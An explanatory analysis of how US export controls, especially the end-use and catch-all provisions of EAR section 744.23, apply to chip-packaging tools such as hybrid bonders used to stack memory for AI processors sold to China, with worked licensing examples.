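# Using end-use and catch-all export controls to reach chip-packaging tools that no control list names

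## How export controls reach a packaging tool, and what packaging tools do

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

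Chipmaking has two stages. In the first, machines in a wafer factory build circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In the second, called back-end packaging, other machines thin the wafer, cut it into chips, stack and join the chips, seal them and test them. Packaging houses, companies that assemble and test chips for others, do much of this work (they are also called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The US equipment controls of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on wafer fabrication because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) aimed them at machines essential to producing "advanced-node integrated circuits", meaning logic and memory chips that meet technical thresholds in the EAR. Many packaging tools remained on the lightest tier of the US control list or off it altogether.

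### Three grounds for controlling one machine

A hybrid bonder is a packaging tool that joins two chips face to face, with their copper contacts touching directly and no solder between them. A government that wants to control its export can require a licence based on the machine itself, the buyer or the intended use.

A government can attach a licence requirement to a machine by describing the machine on a control list. The American list is the Commerce Control List, and each entry has a code, or ECCN, such as 3B001 or 3B991. If an entry that requires a licence for China describes a bonder, the seller needs that licence whichever Chinese company placed the order and whatever the company plans to build.

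A licence requirement can instead apply to the buyer, through a list of companies such as the Entity List, which BIS publishes. A seller may need a licence to ship a bonder to a listed company even if it can ship the same bonder to an unlisted company without one.

An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, whatever the item is. Such a rule could let a maker of camera sensors buy the bonder without a licence but require one if the buyer meant to stack memory for AI processors. The main US example is section 744.23 of the EAR, which covers supplying factories that make advanced chips. Lawyers call an end-use or end-user control a catch-all when it also covers items that appear on no control list.

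BIS puts these grounds to exporters as plain questions. One, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), is "What will they do with it?" Under it, BIS explains that the final use "cannot be a bad end-use". The grounds can overlap, so a single sale may need a licence for more than one reason.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

US rules bind the seller of the bonder only if the machine is "subject to the EAR", the phrase for US export jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out five ways in which an item can qualify:

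- It is in the United States, even if only in transit.
- It is of US origin, wherever it now is.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content. For shipments to China the usual threshold is 25 percent of the item's value, though BIS has abolished the threshold for some chipmaking equipment.
- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant, or from a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product.

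The last two are the foreign direct product rules. A bonder built in Arizona is subject to the EAR and remains so even if a Malaysian owner resells it to China years later. Whether a bonder built in the Netherlands is subject to the EAR depends on its parts and the technology used to make them.

BIS states expressly that US jurisdiction over a tool does not by itself create a licence requirement. A tightly controlled tool falls under an entry such as 3B001 and needs a licence for China. A lightly controlled tool also has an entry, typically 3B991, but is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which require a licence for a handful of countries and not for China. Most Chinese buyers can therefore get it without one. An unlisted tool matches no entry, and exporters classify it as EAR99. It is still subject to the EAR, so an end-use rule can apply to it. If a tool is outside US jurisdiction,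 no US rule on the item applies, whatever the use.

### From finished wafers to an AI processor

The most demanding packaging work in an AI processor concerns its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, a computer's ordinary working memory, joined by vertical connections and placed beside the processor so that data have only a short way to travel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the US control list in December 2024. The entry covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. That entry does not cover the tools that make the stack. The steps below follow the usual order of work, though manufacturers vary it and some join whole wafers before cutting them.

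**Via formation.** An etching machine uses a reactive gas to cut deep, narrow holes into the silicon. Other machines line the holes with an insulator and fill them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires through the chip. The December 2024 rule controls etchers designed for this job if they cut faster than 7 micrometres per minute, keep depth variation across the wafer to 2 percent or less, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At that minimum speed, a hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. BIS chose the ten-to-one ratio because it believes this separates advanced packaging from older processes.

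**Thinning.** A full-size wafer is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, and the copper extends only a small part of the way through. A grinder removes most of the silicon from the back. A second etching machine then removes the last few micrometres to expose the ends of the vias, a step called the reveal etch. This machine must detect when it reaches the copper and correct for uneven grinding, and the US list identifies it partly by those two abilities.

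**Dicing** cuts the wafer into individual chips with a saw, laser or plasma. The chips are thin enough to crack easily, so the equipment has to support them throughout.

**Bonding.** A bonder stacks chips and joins their contacts. Thermocompression bonders use heat, pressure and tiny solder bumps. In hybrid bonding, the chips' faces are first polished extremely flat. The insulating material around the copper contacts sticks when the faces touch, and gentle heating then expands the copper until the two sides fuse. Without solder bumps, the contacts can sit much closer together, which allows more connections and a thinner stack.

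**Mounting on an interposer.** An interposer is a thin slab, often of silicon, that carries very fine wiring. A flip-chip bonder places the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on it, with their contacts facing down. The interposer then goes onto a larger base that connects to the circuit board. A silicon interposer also needs vias, so the via etcher is used here too.

**Encapsulation.** A moulding press forces resin around the chips to protect them and hold them in place.

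**Test.** A prober touches fine needles to the chip's contacts, and a tester runs signals through the needles. Manufacturers repeat the test several times because one bad chip can ruin a stack of good ones.

The table sets each tool against the text of the US list in the December 2024 rule.

| Step | Tool | Usual place of work | Treatment on the US list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via formation | Via etcher | Mostly the wafer factory | Tight (3B001), if it meets the thresholds |
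| Thinning | Backside grinder | Either | Light (3B991), if specially designed for wafers under 100 micrometres |
| Thinning | Reveal etcher | Either | Tight (3B001) |
| Dicing | Saw, laser or plasma cutter | Either, more often the packaging house | Light (3B991), if part of equipment for such thin wafers |
| Bonding | Thermocompression or hybrid bonder | Either | Light (3B991) or unlisted, depending on design |
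| Mounting | Flip-chip bonder | Either | Light (3B991) or unlisted, depending on design |
| Encapsulation | Moulding press | Mostly the packaging house | No match among the assembly tools in 3B991 |
| Test | Prober and tester | Either | Light (3B992) for many; a note exempts memory testers from the main tester entry |

Wafer factories and packaging houses are not sharply separated. The large memory makers run their own packaging lines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, mounts chips on interposers itself. *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* (Wang, 2026) reports that Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean supplier of thermocompression bonders for HBM, intends its new flip-chip bonder for both wafer manufacturers and packaging houses. *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper,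 describes Chinese suppliers of wafer-factory equipment adapting their etching, deposition and polishing technology to bonding, dicing and thinning. A rule that depends on the kind of site where a machine is installed will therefore treat identical machines differently.

The hybrid bonder's own classification is hard to determine. Entry 3B991 covers automated die bonders that can place a chip to within 10 micrometres and move it more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction. A modern bonder easily meets both thresholds, but it must also be specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for units that combine chips with other components, which is unrelated to hybrid bonding. A neighbouring paragraph covers equipment that makes multiple bonds in a single operation. A hybrid bonder arguably fits that wording because it joins thousands of contacts at once, though the paragraph's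 examples are older machines such as tape bonders. If neither paragraph fits, and nothing else on the list does, the machine is EAR99. The classification makes little difference to an ordinary sale from the United States to China, because neither 3B991 nor EAR99 requires a licence. It can matter under the foreign direct product rules, one of which covers 3B991 tools but not EAR99 ones.

### Why packaging matters to China's AI chips

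The most advanced factories print their smallest transistors with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and export controls keep those machines out of China. A designer who cannot shrink the transistors can still put more silicon into a package, stack it, and place memory closer to the processor. The result may use more power and run hotter than a single chip from a better factory, but it can perform better than one would expect from the size of its transistors.

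Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has made this an explicit strategy. In May 2026 its executive He Tingbo presented what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, which Huawei (2026) described as measuring progress by reductions in signal delay instead of dimensions. Its design method, LogicFolding, spreads circuits over several layers of silicon and joins the layers by hybrid bonding, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without EUV, according to Stan's *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law* (2026). In July, Cao's *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law* (2026) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had called the approach crucial for survival.

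Other Chinese companies are also moving into advanced packaging. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, found that specialist packaging companies and start-ups are joining the country's largest assemblers in this work, increasingly targeting AI chips. Analysts cited by Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, see denser stacking as one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap.

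Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for EUV machines, told Kuo (2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*) that packaging can raise a chip's overall performance but cannot fully replace what EUV provides. Zeiss has an interest in that answer, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also skeptical of Huawei's prospects. Caixin Global reported that he thought the approach was sound but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for a decade. Huawei's 2031 figure is a company target, and Chinese firms' published ambitions are better evidence of what they are working on than of what they will achieve.

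### Why drafters turn to end-use rules, and why they hesitate

BIS can add missing tools to the list, as it did for the via etcher and the reveal etcher, but an entry has to describe a machine precisely enough for an exporter to classify it, and machines change. Entry 3B991 still exempts certain mask-making equipment that was on sale before January 1, 1980. In December 2024 BIS deleted a newer entry, on deposition equipment, because its parameters did not capture the machines it was meant for. Numerical thresholds also allow manufacturers to redesign a tool so that it falls outside an entry. A via etcher that cuts at 6.9 micrometres per minute is not covered by the new via etcher entry, however well it performs otherwise.

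The other difficulty is that many tools have ordinary uses. When BIS moved seven kinds of wafer-factory equipment out of 3B001 in the same rule, it explained that they had established uses in making less advanced chips and did not justify a licence requirement for a whole country. That reasoning applies more strongly to bonders and grinders, which makers of phone cameras and memory cards also use. An end-use rule can leave sales to those makers unrestricted, and it covers new bonder models without an amendment.

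An end-use rule is harder for an exporter to apply than a control list. The exporter can check a tool against a list by reading its own specification sheet, but to apply an end-use rule it has to find out what will happen inside a customer's factory, perhaps years after delivery, and a bonder for image sensors may look much like one for memory. Companies raised this problem in comments on BIS's recent chip rules and asked the government to name the factories that make advanced chips. BIS agreed that names would help exporters comply, and added companies to the Entity List alongside the December 2024 rule. It also told exporters to keep checking sales to unlisted buyers for warning signs, since those buyers may still use the machine for a restricted purpose.

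## The US rule on supplying factories that make advanced chips

Section 744.23 of the EAR is the main American end-use control on chipmaking. Some of its paragraphs deal with supercomputers and finished AI chips, but two cover packaging tools: (a)(2), on supplying chip factories, and (a)(4), on supplying companies that build chipmaking equipment. For tools, only (a)(2)(i) is a catch-all. The other provisions apply only to items on the Commerce Control List, and (a)(4) also depends on whether the equipment being built matches an entry on that list.

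### The text since 2022

BIS first wrote the section in October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the original rule set end-use controls on developing and producing chipmaking equipment and three types of advanced chip. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replaced the whole text a year later, but the section still covers both subjects.

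An April 2024 amendment dealt with the intermediate stages of building equipment. Companies raised enough questions about it that BIS rewrote the passage in December 2024, in the same rule that added HBM to the control list. That rule also changed the definition of advanced memory and brought the makers of packaging equipment under (a)(4). In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* amended the section again.

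The next change, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case approval of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and did not address tools. In section 744.23, it changed only the paragraph on how officials review applications.

The most recent rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists its main changes, which include a new end-use control on data centres that serve Chinese companies (section 744.24), licence requirements for AI chips going to five more countries, and the repeal of most of the Diffusion rule. None of the listed changes concerns tools for factories. However, the Diffusion rule had amended section 744.23, so its repeal may have altered some wording there, and an exporter should check the consolidated text before relying on a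 particular paragraph. For tools, the operative wording appears to be in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, last updated in February 2025.

### Working through a sale

Suppose a company in Arizona that makes hybrid bonders receives an order from China. It has to establish what the item is, where it is going, what the buyer will use it for and how much the company knows about that use. If the answers match one of the section's paragraphs, the company must apply for a licence before shipping.

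The item must be subject to the EAR, as a machine built in Arizona is. The company must also classify it, because the section treats a bonder in entry 3B991 differently from one that is EAR99.

Paragraph (a)(2) applies only if the factory is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. The factory's ownership does not matter at this stage, so a South Korean company's memory factory in China is covered, while a Chinese company's packaging plant in Malaysia is not. Paragraph (a)(4), however, can apply to a Chinese toolmaker abroad.

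For the rule to apply, the item's use must be the "development" or "production" of chips or of chipmaking equipment, depending on the paragraph of the rule. The seller must also have "knowledge" of that use at the time of export, which under the EAR includes having reason to know.

The same requirements apply to later reexports of the machine from one foreign country to another and to "in-country" transfers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Chinese sensor maker resells its bonder to an advanced memory factory across town, the resale is a transfer and can need a US licence. The sensor maker can also need a licence if it keeps the bonder but puts it to a new use. Moving the machine from a warehouse to its intended factory is not a transfer, because neither the user nor the use has changed.

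### Any item for a known advanced factory

Paragraph (a)(2)(i) applies when the seller knows that an item will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility that produces advanced-node integrated circuits. It covers "any items subject to the EAR", including an EAR99 bonder, the resin for a moulding press and a replacement seal for a grinder.

The paragraph also covers items that do not help to make advanced chips, if they are going to a facility that makes them. If one building produces both advanced logic and simple camera sensors, a bonder for the sensor line needs a licence too. The government therefore does not have to prove which line a machine served, which would be hard to do from outside the factory. But a buyer with a harmless purpose can lose access to a tool because the same facility also makes advanced chips.

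The paragraph does not apply to buyers marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List, because BIS already requires a licence for those sales under the Entity List rules. Throughout (a)(2), "production" also excludes back-end steps that do not alter a chip's technology level. If bonding is such a step, (a)(2)(i) may not cover a bonder on a packaging line, however much the seller knows about the factory.

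### What counts as an advanced chip

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines an advanced-node integrated circuit by separate tests for logic chips, NAND flash memory (the kind that stores data in phones and solid-state drives) and DRAM. A chip qualifies if it meets any of the criteria for its type:

- Logic: a non-planar transistor architecture, or a production "technology node" of 16/14 nanometres or less.
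- NAND: 128 layers or more.
- DRAM: a memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

A non-planar transistor has a channel that rises from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Chipmakers introduced the design at about the 16/14-nanometre generation, so the two logic criteria mostly identify the same factories. The node figure is partly a trade name and does not measure any one feature of the chip. The architecture criterion is useful because a factory cannot avoid it by relabelling its process.

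The DRAM criteria have changed most, for a reason related to packaging. Until December 2024, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its process had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array, so it measures how finely a factory can print. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that factories could substantially increase memory density while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nanometres, by using a more compact cell or by stacking chips. The old test also failed to cover HBM.

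BIS therefore replaced half-pitch with cell area and density. It first set the limits at 0.0019 square micrometres and 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The area limit was close to the old half-pitch standard. A conventional DRAM cell takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch, so an 18-nanometre half-pitch gives 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially the production of HBM, without changing the current effect of the controls.

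BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), effective January 16, 2025, amended several of the December changes and gave the DRAM definition its present form. By the same arithmetic, a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, so the definition now includes somewhat older processes. The via-count criterion covers dies built for stacking, whatever process made them.

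For a stack, the density test divides the memory capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. A DRAM chip from an old process that holds 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre is well below the limit, but a stack of three holds 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint, which is above it. If the stack sits inside a larger package, the calculation uses the package's area, which lowers the result. At least on this reading of the definition, a company with thinning and bonding tools can turn chips that are not advanced into an advanced product without making any transistor smaller.

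The logic test has no equivalent. Two planar 28-nanometre chips bonded face to face still count as two planar 28-nanometre chips, even if the pair performs like something much newer. Huawei plans to spread a processor's circuits over several bonded layers to get this kind of gain. A factory that relied on this method while keeping planar transistors and an older node could avoid the definition. The definition therefore covers stacked memory much more readily than stacked logic, although both depend on the same bonders.

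### Building by building

Paragraph (a)(2)(i) covers everything used to make chips inside a "facility", and the Bureau of Industry and Security treats each building as a separate facility. A company may therefore run an advanced factory next to an older one and still buy tools for the older one without a licence under (a)(2)(i). If "facility" meant a company's whole campus, a single advanced line would affect supply to dozens of buildings.

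The obvious way to exploit this is to split a restricted production line between two buildings. In December 2024 BIS added a warning sign for exporters, which it calls a red flag, for buildings connected so that chip production can run between them. If one building houses advanced-node production, the exporter has to suspect that the other does too. BIS tells the exporter to resolve the suspicion by requesting an advisory opinion. Otherwise the two buildings count as a single facility and the controls apply to both.

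Large memory makers often package their own chips, which affects how they lay out their sites. A packaging hall that receives wafers over an enclosed bridge from an advanced wafer factory raises the red flag, but one across the road that receives them by truck does not, even though both may use the same bonders to stack the same memory. For the second hall, the exporter has to decide whether any of the work done there counts as producing advanced-node chips, which depends on the back-end exclusion.

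### When the seller does not know what the factory makes

Many sellers cannot tell what process a customer uses. The factory may be new or may refuse to discuss its technology. Paragraph (a)(2)(ii) applies when the seller knows that a facility in one of the covered countries produces chips but does not know whether it produces advanced ones.

This paragraph of the rule covers only items in Product Groups B, C, D and E of Category 3, the electronics category of the Commerce Control List. Those groups contain production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. A backside grinder that meets the terms of 3B991, a lightly controlled entry in Group B, therefore needs a licence when the factory's level is unknown. An EAR99 moulding press needs no licence under this paragraph, and neither does an item in another category, such as a machine tool in Category 2.

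The narrower scope sensibly avoids holding up routine sales to China's many older chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its chip controls as calibrated to affect advanced production without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains. If every unlisted item needed a licence whenever the seller was unsure about a customer, suppliers of gloves, filters and cleaning fluid would have to apply to make sales that almost nobody wants to stop.

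But the narrower scope gives sellers of listed and unlisted tools opposite incentives. The seller of a 3B991 grinder has a reason to investigate, because the licence requirement in (a)(2) falls away if it establishes that the factory makes only older chips. The seller of an unlisted bonder can ship while it is honestly unsure whether the factory makes advanced chips, so it gains nothing by investigating. If it finds an advanced line, (a)(2)(i) applies and it probably loses the sale. The rule that knowledge includes reason to know is meant to stop companies from staying ignorant on purpose, but how well it does so depends on what evidence a seller may ignore.

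### Supplying a Chinese toolmaker

A ban on selling finished machines is less effective if the buyer can import the parts and build its own. Paragraph (a)(4) is meant to prevent this, and it has become more relevant to packaging as Chinese equipment companies move into the field.

Most of these companies began by making machines for wafer factories. Naura and AMEC, leading Chinese suppliers of etching machines, are now entering packaging equipment. Piotech, which built its business on deposition tools, offers hybrid bonders, and Hwatsing, known for polishing machines, sells wafer grinders. The move into packaging is easier for these companies because they already make machines that prepare the flat, clean surfaces that hybrid bonding needs.

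The 2022 version of the rule on equipment makers covered any item subject to the EAR, including unlisted ones. BIS has since narrowed it. Paragraph (a)(4) now requires a licence when an item meets two conditions that both depend on the Commerce Control List:

- The item itself is on the list, in any category.
- It is for developing or producing equipment, components, assemblies or accessories that fall in one of a set of named entries. They include 3B001, 3B002, 3B991, 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994, with a few exclusions, for instance for masks.

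Until December 2024 the paragraph was also limited to equipment for front-end production, meaning work on the wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that limit so that exporters would not have to decide whether a machine is for the front end or the back end, and so that buyers could not obtain parts by claiming they were for packaging equipment and then use them in wafer equipment from the same entry. So BIS extended the rule to packaging toolmakers mainly to protect its controls on the front end. It also invited industry to identify entries that are not used in front-end production, so that it could consider removing them.

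The back-end exclusion applies only to (a)(2), so it does not help a toolmaker. As a result, a Chinese packaging house may be able to buy a finished American bonder without a license because its work is back-end, while American parts sold to a Chinese company that builds a similar bonder require one.

But it needs them only if its bonder falls in one of the named entries, and the first section showed how uncertain that is. Suppose the toolmaker is not on the Entity List and orders from a US supplier a general-purpose processor chip in entry 3A991, a bond head made to the toolmaker's own design, and a box of standard EAR99 fasteners.

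If the bonder belongs in 3B991, the processor and the bond head need a licence, but the fasteners do not. The bond head is on the list because 3B991 also covers parts specially designed for the equipment it describes. If the bonder matches no entry, nothing in the order needs a licence under (a)(4). The processor is still listed, but the bonder and the bond head designed for it are not.

To make this judgement, the supplier must apply the wording of an American list to another company's product, a Chinese machine that may still be being designed. It must do this whether or not the machine itself will ever be subject to the EAR. New designs are the hardest to classify because the packaging paragraphs of 3B991 describe older equipment. The paragraph is therefore least dependable for the machines that would most expand China's stacking capacity.

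The rule is easier to apply when the toolmaker also builds equipment with a clear classification. If a company makes both bonders and etchers, and a supplier has reason to know that some of the processors it sells to the company will go into etchers covered by 3B001, the supplier needs a licence for those processors. Some buyers are also on the Entity List, including Naura and Piotech, which BIS added in December 2024. The licence requirement for those two companies extends to unlisted items. The gaps in (a)(4) matter most for young companies that are not yet on any list.

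Paragraph (a)(4) also covers parts that pass through other countries. A US company might sell a listed chip to a Japanese maker of positioning stages, which builds it into a stage for a Chinese bonder. The US company needs a licence for its sale to the Japanese company if it knows about this use, the bonder is in a named entry, and the bonder's maker has its headquarters in China. This applies even if the Chinese company's workshop is in Vietnam.

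### The temporary licence for outsourced work

American and allied equipment companies also have parts made in China, and (a)(4) would interfere with that trade. A Dutch bonder company might hire a Chinese workshop to build a subassembly and need a listed American component sent there. The workshop would be producing part of a chipmaking machine in China, which (a)(4) restricts.

BIS deals with this through General Order No. 4, which contains a temporary general licence for less restricted parts, components and equipment. A general licence lets companies ship without applying for a licence for each sale. This one covers work that a Chinese company does at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or in an allied or partner country in Country Groups A:5 and A:6. A Chinese toolmaker designing its own bonder cannot use it, even if the component and the workshop are the same.

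Under the December 2024 rule, the licence runs until December 31, 2026 for items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls only for anti-terrorism reasons and for equipment that the rule added to the list. BIS granted the extra time to avoid disrupting chip supply chains. Unless BIS extends the licence again, a supplier to such a workshop will have to apply for individual licences from January 2027.

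### Notices, exceptions and licence decisions

Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a licence for exports that the general wording does not cover. It does this by informing a company that a specific export to a certain end user needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, one of the section's restricted end uses. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could require a licence for an unlisted bonder going to a factory whose level is unknown, even though (a)(2)(ii) does not.

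Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give an individual company such a notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a written one must follow within two working days. BIS may also inform everyone by amending the EAR. The lack of a notice from BIS does not excuse an exporter that already has the knowledge described in paragraph (a).

An individual notice is quick and precise, but it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor selling a similar bonder to the same factory may know nothing about it. BIS also has to learn of the sale first, and the seller of an unlisted tool that needs no licence may not file an application that would alert it. Paragraph (b) works best against a buyer that American intelligence has already identified, and BIS can often use the Entity List against such a buyer too.

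In many parts of the EAR, a company that meets published conditions can use a licence exception to ship without applying for a licence. Paragraph (c), however, allows no exceptions for sales to chip factories under (a)(2), and only the few named in section 740.2 for sales to toolmakers under (a)(4).

In December 2024 BIS created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility for certain factories on the Entity List that do not currently make advanced chips. The exception removes only the requirement that comes from the Entity List. Section 744.23 still applies in full, despite the monitoring that the exception requires. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation of equipment within 30 days, and confirm every year that nobody is using the machine for advanced-node production. If the seller learns that the use has changed, it must tell BIS within one business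 day. The exception is open to tools in 3B991, and one factory was eligible at launch.

When an exporter applies for a licence, the starting point depends largely on where the buyer has its headquarters. Officials begin from a presumption of denial for destinations in Macau and Country Group D:5 and for companies based there. They begin from a presumption of approval if the end user has its headquarters in the United States or a country in Groups A:5 or A:6 and no company from the restricted countries owns a majority of it. An application to ship a bonder to Samsung's memory factory in China is therefore much more likely to succeed than one to ship the same bonder to a Chinese competitor, although both shipments need a licence.

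Officials decide other applications case by case, for example when a foreign-made item performs the same function and does not need a licence under section 744.23. This could matter a good deal for packaging, because important suppliers of bonders are outside the United States, including Besi, a Dutch company that is a leading maker of hybrid bonders. A US company that wants to sell to a Chinese factory can argue that a refusal would only hand the order to Besi. If BIS accepts that the Dutch machine does the same job and needs no licence under the section, the presumption of denial no longer applies. Officials still consider the technology level, the customer, its compliance plan and whether the seller had already signed a contract before deciding whether to approve the sale.

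The case-by-case route added in January 2026 is for finished AI chips and does nothing for an exporter of packaging tools.

### One bonder, three buyers

The Arizona company now has orders for the same hybrid bonder from three Chinese customers, none of which is on the Entity List. The company has concluded that the bonder matches no control list entry and is EAR99. In this example, each factory will use the machine for work that counts as production, so the back-end exclusion does not apply.

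One customer is a memory company, and the seller knows that its factory makes DRAM above the density limit. The sale needs a licence under (a)(2)(i), and no exception applies. Officials will presumably refuse the licence unless the seller can show that an equivalent foreign machine is available.

Another customer runs a new chip factory and will not discuss its process. The seller has made reasonable enquiries and found no sign of advanced production. Paragraph (a)(2)(i) does not apply because the seller lacks the knowledge it requires, and paragraph (a)(2)(ii) does not apply because the bonder is not on the list, so the seller can ship it.

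The remaining customer is a toolmaker that plans to take the bonder apart and develop a rival. That is "development" of equipment, but it meets neither condition of (a)(4), because the American bonder is unlisted and a close copy would be too. The company can ship this one as well, even though the sale may over time add more to China's packaging capacity than one machine in one factory would.

The results are different if BIS decides that the bonder belongs in 3B991.

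| Buyer in China | Bonder on no list (EAR99) | Bonder in 3B991 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory known to make advanced chips | Licence needed, (a)(2)(i) | Licence needed, (a)(2)(i) |
| Factory of unknown level | No licence needed | Licence needed, (a)(2)(ii) |
| Toolmaker developing a close copy | No licence needed | Licence needed, (a)(4) |

The classification hardly matters in an ordinary sale to China, but it determines whether two of the three orders here need a licence. BIS could achieve the same result by adding a clear paragraph on hybrid bonders to 3B991. Under (a)(2), sales to factories known to make only older chips would still not need a licence, and a seller that did not know what a factory made would have to find out or apply for one.

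## Whether packaging counts as "production"

Under the EAR's general definition, producing a chip includes packaging it. Section 744.23(a)(5) narrows "production" for the rule on supplying advanced chip factories. It excludes back-end steps that do not alter the chip's "technology level", which the section does not define. Moulding, dicing and final testing therefore almost certainly fall outside the rule. It is uncertain whether the rule covers HBM-stacking tools, which matter most for AI processors.

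### The general definition

Section 772.1 defines "production" for the whole EAR. In its October 2023 response to public comments, BIS explained that the term covers all production stages, including manufacture, integration, assembly and testing. A maker of automated test equipment had argued that its machines belonged under "use", the separate EAR term for operating, installing, maintaining and repairing an item. The company reasoned that its testers check existing chips and so do not help produce them. BIS disagreed because the definition of production explicitly lists testing.

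Neither answer mentions packaging, but a definition that includes assembling and testing a chip can hardly leave out sealing it in resin between those steps. A note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to a different rule in December 2024 supports this reading. The note, which concerns chips inside foreign-made machines, counts assembly, testing and packaging as production of an integrated circuit, along with wafer fabrication. The exclusion in (a)(5) is further evidence, since BIS would not have needed to exclude packaging if "production" did not already include it.

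Another set of Commerce Department rules, for companies that receive federal chip subsidies, defines semiconductor manufacturing as wafer production, fabrication or packaging, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Semiconductor manufacturing*. Those rules do not govern exports, but they show that the department can include packaging explicitly when it wants to. They define packaging quite narrowly, as enclosing a chip in a protective container and giving it external power and signal connections. Joining memory chips to one another inside a stack does not fit that description well.

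### How BIS came to exclude back-end steps

The October 2022 rule covered items for use at a "semiconductor fabrication" facility that made advanced chips. A test machine could therefore need a licence because of where it was used. One supplier objected that this made no policy sense for its testers, because they did not affect the characteristics that made a chip advanced. It asked BIS to exempt items used exclusively in back-end work, whether they were on the control list or EAR99.

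BIS first addressed the question in guidance posted on January 25, 2023. That October, BIS agreed with the supplier and added the guidance to the regulation as paragraph (a)(5). The paragraph excludes assembly, testing, packaging and other back-end steps from "production", as long as they do not change the chip's technology level. An exporter unsure whether a step is back-end, or whether it changes the technology level, may ask BIS for a written advisory opinion.

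Another change in the same rule made the exclusion more important. BIS replaced "fabrication" with "production" in these provisions because some companies had taken a fabrication facility to mean only the clean room, and it wanted to cover late-stage product engineering and early manufacturing steps as well. But "production" also includes assembly and testing. Without the exclusion in (a)(5), any Chinese packaging house that handled advanced chips would have counted as an advanced factory, and American suppliers would have needed a licence to sell it even moulding resin.

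Another commenter distinguished two kinds of test equipment. Process-control equipment measures whether the deposition, lithography and other machines in a wafer factory are working properly. Screening equipment checks whether individual finished devices are good enough to ship. BIS replied that process-control equipment appeared to belong to the front end. Screening equipment qualifies for the exclusion if the factory uses it exclusively in back-end stages that do not alter the technology level.

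The word "exclusively" could matter a good deal for packaging tools because wafer factories and packaging lines use many of the same machines. For example, a polisher that prepares wafers for hybrid bonding can also flatten the wiring layers of a new chip. If a factory uses one polisher for both jobs, BIS's answer suggests that the exclusion does not cover it.

BIS last updated section 744.23 in February 2025, and paragraph (a)(5) of that version has the same wording as in the October 2023 rule. BIS had rewritten the definition of advanced DRAM twice by February 2025.

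### A packaging line and the building around it

Paragraph (a)(2)(i) uses "production" in two tests: whether the buyer will use the item to develop or produce chips, and whether production of advanced-node chips occurs in the building. The exclusion applies to all of (a)(2), so it affects both tests.

Suppose a separate packaging house receives finished wafers of advanced processors and only cuts, mounts, seals and tests the chips. None of this work is production for the purposes of (a)(2), so the building is not an advanced facility, even though the chips are advanced. Paragraph (a)(2)(ii), on factories of unknown level, does not apply either, because it covers only buildings where production of integrated circuits occurs. A US supplier therefore needs no licence under (a)(2) to sell the packaging house a packaging tool, listed or unlisted, although the Entity List or the control list may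 still require one.

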